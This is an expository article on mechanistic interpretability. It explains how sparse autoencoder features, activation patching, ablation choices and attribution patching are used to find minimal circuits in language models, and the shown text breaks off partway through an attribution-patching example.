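# Causal activation patching on sparse features: finding the minimal circuit a language model needs for a task

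## Background: features, interventions and circuits

Causal activation patching on sparse features is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. A researcher picks a narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, splits the model's internal activity into many candidate parts, alters those parts, and records how the output changes. The goal is to find a circuit, which is a subset of the parts, with their connections, that accounts for the task. A person is more likely to be able to explain how the model does the task if the circuit is small.

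### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Most current models use the transformer architecture. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Every layer then adds to the vector twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalisation step, as

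$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions. In "The athlete that the managers like", the fact that "athlete" is singular has to reach the final position through some attention head before it can affect the next verb. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector $h$ by a matrix $W_1$ to map it into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$, the output projection, to return to the original width: $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$.

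After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Since every update is an addition, the final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. This lets researchers describe the contribution of a single head or MLP. It also means that a component in layer 2 can affect layer 9 both directly and through the components in between, so even a small model has many possible connections.

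### Why neurons are awkward units

The obvious parts to try first are neurons, the single coordinates of the model's activation vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for coordinates that the architecture makes special. In an MLP, these are the coordinates of the hidden vector before the output projection. There $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to expect a meaningful quantity to line up with one of them. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate them and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. Other papers use "neuron" for any coordinate, including those after the output projection, so comparisons between neurons and features depend on which definition is used.

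Even the privileged coordinates are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes an MLP neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction in activation space instead of its own coordinate. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere, and activating one looks like slightly activating its near neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, neighbouring features are rarely active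 together and there is little interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

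The idea that large language models do the same is popular but not settled. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls superposition a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity, and Barez and colleagues still list it as a hypothesis two years later. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$; if it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. For circuit-finding, the cause of polysemanticity matters less than its presence, because a diagram of forty neurons that each respond to four unrelated things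 explains very little.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, after the language model is finished, to rewrite the model's activations in more readable parts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

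Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a learned direction of length 1, the same for every input. The feature's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the weight on that direction for a given input, and it is exactly zero for most $i$. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $N$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

An encoder computes the activations $f_i$. In Bricken and colleagues' version, it subtracts an offset from $\mathbf{x}$, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds another offset and sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ has a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking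 every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{v}_i$ to compensate.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues, for example, decomposed the same 512-neuron layer using dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. A claim that a circuit contains fifty features is therefore relative to a particular dictionary. The features also do not fully reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$. Marks and colleagues report that the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance of $\mathbf{x}$ in their SAEs, and they keep it in the graph as error nodes so that the sum stays exact.

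The SAE's training objective does not include the language model's output, so an SAE can find a direction that activates selectively on plural nouns but that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be non-causal, and only an intervention can show whether a given feature is causal.

### Activation patching and the indirect effect

If a classifier trained on a model's activations can tell singular subjects from plural ones, that shows a correlation between the activations and grammatical number. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) object that such classifiers are not connected to the model's predictions, so the information may be in the activations by coincidence, without the model using it. To test for a causal effect, one has to change the activation and see whether the prediction changes.

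Activation patching does this with a pair of inputs. Marks and colleagues use "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, with the metric

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x).$$

A model that gets agreement right gives a negative $m$ on the first and a positive $m$ on the second. The experimenter first runs the model on "The teachers" and stores its activations. The second run is on "The teacher", but at one chosen node $a$ the experimenter overwrites the activation with the stored value, $a_{\text{patch}}$, and lets all later layers compute as usual. The change in the metric is the indirect effect of the node:

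$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It means the experimenter sets $a$ to the value, whatever the earlier layers computed. Ordinary conditioning would instead select inputs on which $a$ happens to take that value, and those inputs would differ from "The teacher" in other ways too.

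To take invented numbers, if $m$ is $-3$ on "The teacher" and $+3$ on "The teachers", and patching one node raises $m$ on the first input to $-1$, then the node's indirect effect is $+2$, a third of the difference between the two inputs. When the node is an SAE feature, patching it adds $(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}})\,\mathbf{v}_i$ to the activation vector and leaves the other features, the offset and the error term at their clean values. A feature with the same activation on both inputs therefore has an indirect effect of zero, even if it is important to the sentence in other respects.

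The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a method of causal inference that separates the routes by which a cause reaches an outcome. Vig and colleagues illustrate it with Pearl's example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the change of input corresponds to the drug and the node corresponds to the aspirin.

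Their test case was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. The indirect effect of a neuron is the change in this ratio when the sentence still contains "nurse" but the neuron takes its value from the "man" sentence. This kind of analysis is easier on neural networks than on patients, because anyone with the model's weights can run both versions of the same sentence, whereas a doctor never sees how the same patient would have responded to the other drug.

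### Necessary parts and sufficient sets

A component is necessary for a task if removing it makes the model fail. A set of components is sufficient if the model can still perform the task with everything else removed. Either property can easily occur without the other. If two heads supply the same information and the task needs only one of them, neither head is necessary, though the pair may be. If the task needs different information from each head, both are necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

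Both situations occur in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They found "backup" heads that start copying a name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are removed. Their MLP experiments show redundancy, or something like it, on a larger scale. The model still performed well on their task when they removed any one MLP other than the first, but removing all the MLPs after the first destroyed its performance. Someone who tested the MLPs only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that eleven of the twelve did not matter.

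One-at-a-time tests are more misleading for some tasks than for others. For gender bias, Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the heads' separate indirect effects with the effect of patching all heads together. The two differed by at most 11.3%, so the heads worked nearly independently on that task. Because a researcher cannot know beforehand whether this will be true of a new task, nodes with large indirect effects are only candidates for the circuit.

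If a model is viewed as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the influences of earlier nodes on later ones, a circuit is a subgraph proposed to perform the task. Wang and colleagues test a proposed circuit by replacing the activation of every node outside it with an uninformative value, then comparing the resulting output with the full model's. This comparison shows how sufficient the circuit is, which is the idea behind the measure called faithfulness. Some researchers look for one circuit that covers a whole dataset of similar prompts, while others trace a circuit for a single prompt, which may not hold for other prompts.

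### From attention heads to features

Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020 and found that effects were concentrated in a few attention heads. On sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, patching the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small shifted the model's gender bias as much as patching all 144, partly because many of the other heads reduced the effect. They identified which heads matter, but not how those heads work together.

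In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it ranked the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Working backwards from the logits, largely by hand, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the correct name less likely, for reasons Wang and colleagues could only guess at.

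*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) described the procedure that such studies shared. Researchers choose a task, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove the parts the task does not need. The paper automated the last step with the ACDC algorithm, which removes edges one by one. On GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Researchers still had to choose the units into which the model was divided.

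In March 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features instead of heads and neurons, which they argued were too polysemantic to make very useful circuits. In their paper, published at ICLR in 2025, they say they were inspired partly by Huben and colleagues' small feature-based algorithm for matching parentheses. Chris Olah and others had already defined circuits in terms of features in 2020, as Wang and colleagues point out when they describe the heads in their own circuit as a coarser substitute.

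Finer units make the search much larger. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Marks and colleagues worked on Pythia-70M, a smaller model with six layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers, and gave each dictionary 32,768 features, 64 times the length of the vector. Each layer has one dictionary each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which gives about 98,000 features per layer and 590,000 in the model, without counting token positions separately. The number of possible connections grows even faster. Two such dictionaries have over a billion possible feature pairs between them, compared with 32,000 edges in ACDC's entire graph.

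Sparsity narrows the search because most features are inactive on any given pair of prompts and can be excluded immediately. But different prompts activate different features, and running the model separately for every remaining node and edge is still far too slow. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate most indirect effects from gradients instead of measuring them. This makes the search feasible, but the accuracy of the estimates still needs to be checked.

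## Setting up the experiment: task, dictionaries and replacement values

Every indirect effect depends on choices the researcher makes before patching: which prompts to compare, how to score the output, where in the model to place the dictionaries, what to do with the part of an activation that the dictionaries don't reconstruct, and which value to substitute for a feature's activation. Two researchers can therefore find different circuits for the same task in the same model.

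### Prompts, metrics and token positions

Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M with four sentence templates. The two inputs in each pair differ only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural.

| Template | Clean input | Patch input | Verb forms in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | is − are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | likes − like |
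| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | do − does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | has − have |

The metric is the log-probability of the verb form that fits the patch input minus that of the form that fits the clean input. In the last two templates, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would often be wrong.

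Using a pair of inputs restricts the search to features that change between the two. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used pairs with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters. Between about 10,700 and 31,100 of the roughly 426,000 features changed on each example, and only those could receive a score.

The choice of patch input therefore determines which features the circuit can include. In the indirect-object task, the model should continue with the name that has occurred only once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe patch inputs that fill the same template with three different names, so no name occurs twice. Li and Subramani instead swap the two names, which changes the answer but leaves one name repeated. A feature that detects only that *some* name has occurred twice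 changes under the three-name design but not under the swap, so only the three-name design can put it in the circuit.

Some patch inputs change several things at once. For addition, Li and Subramani pair a problem such as "47 + 63" with another random problem. Both the operands and the answer differ, so a large effect alone does not show whether a feature represents an operand or the answer.

Other behaviours have no obvious counterpart prompt to patch from. Marks and colleagues also looked for circuits behind ordinary next-token predictions in free text, using single prompts and estimating the effect of setting a feature to zero. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did the same with garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest a reading that later turns out to be wrong. The opening "After the politician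 signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" starts a new clause. Single prompts suited their question of whether features for both readings are active on the same ambiguous words. But without a second prompt to cancel out what the two share, the search can also return features for general grammar or the topic.

The metric needs as much care as the prompts. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$,

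$$\log P(a) - \log P(b) = z_a - z_b,$$

because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum. The log-probability difference and the logit difference are the same number. This number isolates the choice between two answers, and a patch that raises the logits of all verbs equally leaves it alone. For the same reason it misses a patch that makes both answers implausible.

The log-probability of the correct answer alone is $z_a - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so it also falls when some unrelated token becomes more likely. Li and Subramani use it for all six of their tasks. It is often the natural choice for free text, which has a correct next token but no particular wrong one to compare it with.

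Hanna and Mueller subtract probabilities instead of their logarithms, so the result depends on the two tokens' combined probability. A logit difference of 2 means that one token is about 7.4 times as likely as the other. If their combined probability is 1, the difference in probabilities is 0.76, but if it is 0.1, the difference is 0.08. Hanna and Mueller ran into a related problem with one of their three sentence types, where the model gave little probability to either chosen token and often gave more to "to", which fits both readings. They dropped that type from the rest of the study. This is worth checking before looking for a circuit, because a metric on two improbable tokens can produce a circuit for a choice the model rarely makes.

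Templates also let a researcher treat one feature at two positions as two nodes. In sentences built like "The athlete that the managers like", the second word is always the main subject and the fifth is always the other noun. A plural-noun feature affects the choice of verb when it is active on the second word but should not when it is active on the fifth, so merging the two nodes would hide the distinction under study. Marks and colleagues therefore keep positions separate when they use templates, and average each node's effect over examples.

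In free text the fifth word has no fixed role, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions in a prompt before averaging over prompts, and each feature appears in the circuit once. The sum can hide opposing effects. To take invented numbers, if zeroing a feature changes the metric by $-2$ at one noun and by $+1.5$ at another, the total is $-0.5$, which might be too small for the feature to be included in the circuit. The two conventions also give different circuit sizes, since a feature that matters at three positions counts as three nodes when positions are kept separate and as one node when its effects are summed.

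### Where the dictionaries go

An SAE on an attention or MLP output decomposes what that block adds to the residual stream, while an SAE on the residual stream decomposes everything that has accumulated there. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for all three sites in every layer and one more for the embeddings, so they can see which block writes a piece of information and what the stream contains afterwards.

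For six layers this takes 19 dictionaries. A model with 80 layers, such as Llama 70B, would need 240, according to the research post *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*. The post proposes using fewer, and describes circuits in Google's Gemma 2 9B built from four SAEs, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Information from earlier layers can reach later ones only through the residual stream, so each of the four dictionaries has to represent all the information that later layers use for the task.

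The drawback is that these dictionaries don't show where the model computes anything. If an early layer determines which name to output and only the last layers use it, features for that name must appear in every dictionary in between, even if the middle layers do nothing to it. One reader of the post objected that, in the extreme case, a single SAE on the final layer with all its features kept would reproduce the model's behaviour up to reconstruction error but explain almost nothing about how the model produced it. The reply was that the features at successive checkpoints still describe the input and output of the block of layers between them. That is useful, but a claim about what the model must represent at certain depths is weaker than a claim about how it computes the answer. As a compromise, the post suggests training each dictionary on the *change* in the residual stream over the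 preceding ten or so layers.

MLP layers pose a different problem. Suppose that patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some feature after it. The influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so on another prompt the same surname feature might have no such effect, or a feature for English surnames might have it too. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), use this example to argue for replacing the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ and learns to predict its output as a sparse sum of features:

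$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1 .$$

An SAE on the same MLP's output can have the same architecture as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$ from $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$ itself. It therefore represents the result of the MLP's computation and can't replace the computation as a transcoder does. Each transcoder feature has a direction in the MLP's input space that determines when it activates and a direction in the MLP's output space that it writes. Part of the connection between two transcoder features is therefore the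 same for every prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions about as well as SAEs or better at a given sparsity. However, a transcoder is trained to match only the MLP's output, so it can reach the right output by a different intermediate step from the one the neurons perform. A circuit made of its features therefore describes the original MLP only to the extent that the transcoder is a valid substitute for it.

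In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. A single node can then represent information that per-layer dictionaries would represent repeatedly. Researchers also mix methods. For example, *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) combines SAEs on the residual stream and attention outputs with transcoders for the MLPs.

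### Keeping or removing the error node

With error nodes, the model gives the same outputs as it did before Marks and colleagues inserted the SAEs. Otherwise, the reconstruction errors of many SAEs would compound from layer to layer and could ruin the model's performance before anyone patched a feature.

The share of variance in the error node varies widely. Marks and colleagues put it at 1–15%, although their layer-by-layer evaluation shows 8–17% for the attention outputs. On Li and Subramani's prompts for Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained share ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22, where the error node is too large to treat as a small correction.

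Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream error nodes from their agreement circuits badly disrupted the model and lowered the best performance a circuit could reach. Removing only the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage. This makes sense because removing an error node from an attention or MLP output loses part of one update, while removing one from the residual stream loses part of everything accumulated up to that point.

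*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* argues against using error nodes because they reward bad dictionaries. For example, a good SAE might represent the subject's number with 20 features, all of which the circuit needs. A worse SAE might miss most of that information, leaving it in the error node. The circuit would then need perhaps five features and one error node to perform equally well. The worse SAE's circuit would score better on the usual measure, performance for a given number of nodes, even though a person could interpret less of it.

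The objection is right about the measure, but it does not discredit every circuit with error nodes. In the agreement tasks, ablating a few features eliminated performance even with every error node in place, so the error nodes were not producing the answer by themselves. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs. If a researcher reports that share next to the node count, the bad SAE in the example above no longer looks good.

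The Gemma post leaves out error nodes. With only four SAEs, reconstruction errors have less chance to compound, and a poor dictionary lowers the circuit's score, as it should. But a low score could then mean either that the search missed a feature or that the dictionary never had it. Later layers also have to work from imperfect reconstructions. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the distribution of SAE reconstructions with that of a model's natural activations and found a measurable gap. They stress that such a gap does not by itself make a method invalid.

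Good reconstruction does not guarantee good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. One type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of those features, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. The size of the error node is worth reporting, but a small error node does not show that the dictionary's features are good.

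### Which value to write over a feature

Removing a feature means giving it some other value, and different values answer different questions.

Setting a feature to zero tests what the model does without it. For a neuron, the result is hard to interpret because zero may not mean absence. If a residual-stream coordinate stays close to 5 on all text, setting it to 0 gives the later layers a value they don't normally receive. Hanna and Mueller argue that zero is defensible for SAE features. The SAE's constant offset $\mathbf{b}$ supplies roughly the average activation, and a feature becomes non-zero only when it moves the activation away from that average, so most features are normally zero.

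The argument has exceptions. Hanna and Mueller found some features that are active on almost all text, and zero is as unusual a value for them as it is for the coordinate that stays near 5. The contrast with neurons is also weaker for an MLP's hidden neurons, before the output projection, than for coordinates after it. Hidden neurons are often at or near zero when the nonlinearity suppresses negative inputs, while the later coordinates have no such resting value.

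Zeroing also removes information that all the prompts in a task share. One task in the Gemma post is to predict the output of short Python programs. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to include every feature that indicates the text is Python, since the model cannot do the task without them. The post therefore uses mean ablation, which sets a feature to its average over the task's prompts. Miller and colleagues explain that this preserves information that is constant across the dataset and deletes only what varies. A circuit found with mean ablation shows what the model needs to tell one prompt in the task from another, and can be much smaller than one found with zero ablation, which shows what the model needs to do the task at all.

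For templated prompts, both the Gemma post and Marks and colleagues compute the average activation separately at each position. Suppose a subject feature has activation 10 at the second word of a five-word sentence and 0 at the others. Its mean over the whole sentence is 2, which is wrong at every position. The position-specific means, 10 and 0, preserve the fact that the second word is the subject. Free text has no matching positions to average over, so zero ablation is the only option there, according to the Gemma post.

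Even a position-specific mean can be a value the feature never takes. If a plural feature has activation 8 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of both, its mean is 4. Later layers may respond to 4 as they would to a plural subject, to a singular one, or in some other way. Sparse features are especially prone to this problem because they are often either off or clearly on.

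Patching from a counterfactual prompt avoids the problem by using a value that the model actually produced. Setting the plural feature on "The teacher" to its value on "The teachers" tests whether this feature carries the difference between the two. The result applies only to that contrast. The experimenter can also patch in the other direction, running the model on the patch input and inserting clean values to see which of them restore the original answer. Miller and colleagues point out that the two directions are not interchangeable when testing a whole circuit. If the model runs on the clean input and everything outside the circuit takes patch values, clean information can flow only through the circuit. That information can also escape through connections outside the circuit if the model instead runs on the patch input and the circuit takes clean values.

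The broadest form of resampling takes the replacement value from any other text. This tests whether the feature is really irrelevant, since any value it normally takes should then work. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes this as a strictly harder test than mean ablation and reports that it was much harder for circuits to pass in early experiments. The paper still uses mean ablation, on the view that using the weaker test is not too serious a loss.

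The disadvantage of random draws is that they break the correlations between features. A feature for "plural noun" might take a value from a text about chemistry while neighbouring features still describe a teacher. Cluster resampling is meant to prevent this. At a given layer and token position, the researcher searches the training data for tokens on which the features to be kept have similar values, fills in all the other features from those tokens, and averages the results over several draws. This tests whether the kept features are enough to infer the rest.

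In tests on a four-layer character model trained on Shakespeare, cluster resampling gave smaller circuits than zero ablation, and ordinary resampling did worst. In one example, cluster resampling needed 20 features and zero ablation needed 59 to get similarly close to the model's original output. But cluster resampling can leave out a feature the model uses if that feature's value is predictable. The smaller circuit is therefore a shorter description of the model's state, not evidence that the other 39 features are unused. Cluster resampling also requires a slow search through the training data, which is a much bigger problem for large models than for this one, with its 216,000 parameters.

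Two other replacement values appear mostly in work on heads and neurons. One comes from adding Gaussian noise to the input embeddings and patching from the resulting activations, but this can take the model far from its usual states. The other, optimal ablation, is the constant that minimises the model's loss, so that a component doesn't look important merely because its replacement was harmful. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares it with mean, resampled and counterfactual values by plotting circuit size against performance for each.

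How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the experiment. When Li and Subramani removed circuits of heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of hidden MLP neurons, and they did not repeat the comparison for SAE features. Miller and colleagues found that small changes in method often led to very different faithfulness scores. These results are compatible because Li and Subramani removed only the circuit, whereas faithfulness tests usually replace everything outside it, so an unsuitable value can disrupt the model in far more places.

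Even replacement values taken from real prompts can produce activations the model would not naturally have. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around a point $\mathbf{c}$. The points $\mathbf{c} + (r, 0)$ and $\mathbf{c} + (0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives $\mathbf{c} + (r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate patching can leave the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

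Patching can also create unnatural combinations of features. Patching only the plural feature into "The teacher" may leave a singular feature active next to it, a state that no ordinary sentence produces. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave dormant. In the pernicious case, the model may switch from "is" to "are", as the researcher predicted, but through a pathway it never uses on real text. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is hard to catch because nobody has a list of which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason. Patching related features together and repeating the experiment with a second replacement value make it less likely that a result comes from one unnatural combination.

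### What a report of a circuit must state

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. For a feature circuit, the dictionary adds more choices to those they list. A reader can interpret a circuit, or compare its size with another's, only if the report states:

- the prompts, exactly how each patch input differs from its clean input, and how often the model gets the task right;
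- the metric as a formula, with the tokens it compares and how much probability they hold;
- the site, type and size of every dictionary, and the variance it leaves unexplained on the task's own prompts;
- whether the same feature at two positions counts once or twice;
- whether the error nodes stay in, whether they can be ablated, what share of the effect passes through them, and how the circuit performs without them;
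- the replacement value, including the dataset and positions behind any average;
- which input the model runs on, whether the intervention changes nodes or edges, and whether it applies to the circuit or to everything outside it.

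## Measuring the effect of each feature

The prompts, metric, dictionaries and replacement value together determine each feature's indirect effect. Exact patching measures this effect one feature at a time, while gradient methods estimate it for all features at once.

### Patching one feature exactly

Take "The teacher" as the clean input, "The teachers" as the patch input, and a feature that is active on plural nouns. To measure its indirect effect at one site and one token position, the experimenter:

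1. runs the model on "The teachers", encodes the activation at that site with the SAE, and stores the feature's activation, say 8;
2. runs the model on "The teacher" up to the same site and encodes the activation $\mathbf{x}$, which gives the clean activation of every feature (0 for this one) and the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction;
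3. changes this one feature's activation from 0 to 8;
4. decodes, by adding up the feature directions with their weights and the constant offset;
5. adds the clean error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ back;
6. writes the result in place of $\mathbf{x}$, lets the later layers run, and subtracts the clean value of the metric from the new one.

Without step 5, the measured effect would include the damage from imperfect reconstruction. To patch an error node, the experimenter keeps all the feature activations and swaps in the error vector from the patch input.

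The experimenter does not run the encoder again on the edited vector, because feature directions overlap and the encoder might also return slightly different activations for neighbouring features. Dictionaries in later layers still encode their inputs, so the features and errors there respond to the patch, as the definition of the indirect effect requires.

Exact patching needs two runs per pair of prompts to store the activations, then one more run per node. Marks and colleagues report the average number of active features for each of their 19 Pythia-70M dictionaries, and on ordinary text these averages add up to about 1,860 per token. In "The athlete that the managers like", the clean and patch inputs first differ at the second word, so five positions can have an effect. That makes roughly 10,000 features to patch for one pair of prompts, and three million runs for a dataset of 300 pairs.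 Each run can start from the patched layer, and a computer can process many runs at once, but a larger model has more layers, more features and slower runs. Exact patching is therefore practical for testing a few hundred chosen features, but not for finding them.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a calculation. Consider the metric $m$ as a function of a single node's activation $a$, with the rest of the clean run fixed up to that point. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

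$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) = m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

The indirect effect is $m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}})$. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the estimate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

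A feature's estimated effect is the product of two numbers, the rate at which the metric changes as the feature's activation rises and the change in activation between the two inputs. If the metric rises by 0.2 per unit of activation and the activation goes from 0 to 8, the estimated effect is 1.6.

The method is fast because one backward pass gives the gradient for every node. The backward pass, which training software already includes, starts from a single output number and works back through the network, using the chain rule to compute that number's derivative with respect to every intermediate quantity. Two forward passes supply the clean and patch activations, so each pair needs three passes regardless of the number of features. For 300 pairs, this takes 900 passes, compared with three million runs for exact patching.

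The gradient has to come from the input the model runs on. Li and Subramani insert clean activations into a run on the patch input, so they compute the gradient on the patch input. If a researcher has only one prompt and ablates features to zero, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is 0 and the estimate is minus the activation times its gradient.

Zero ablation also includes features that a pair of prompts would cancel out. In the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Marks and colleagues found features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of every text. These features can have large effects on the output, but nobody could tell what they represented, and the team left them out when labelling features.

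Attribution patching assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean value. An invented example shows how badly this can fail. Let the metric depend on a feature through

$$m(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1), \qquad a_{\text{clean}} = 0.5, \qquad a_{\text{patch}} = 3.$$

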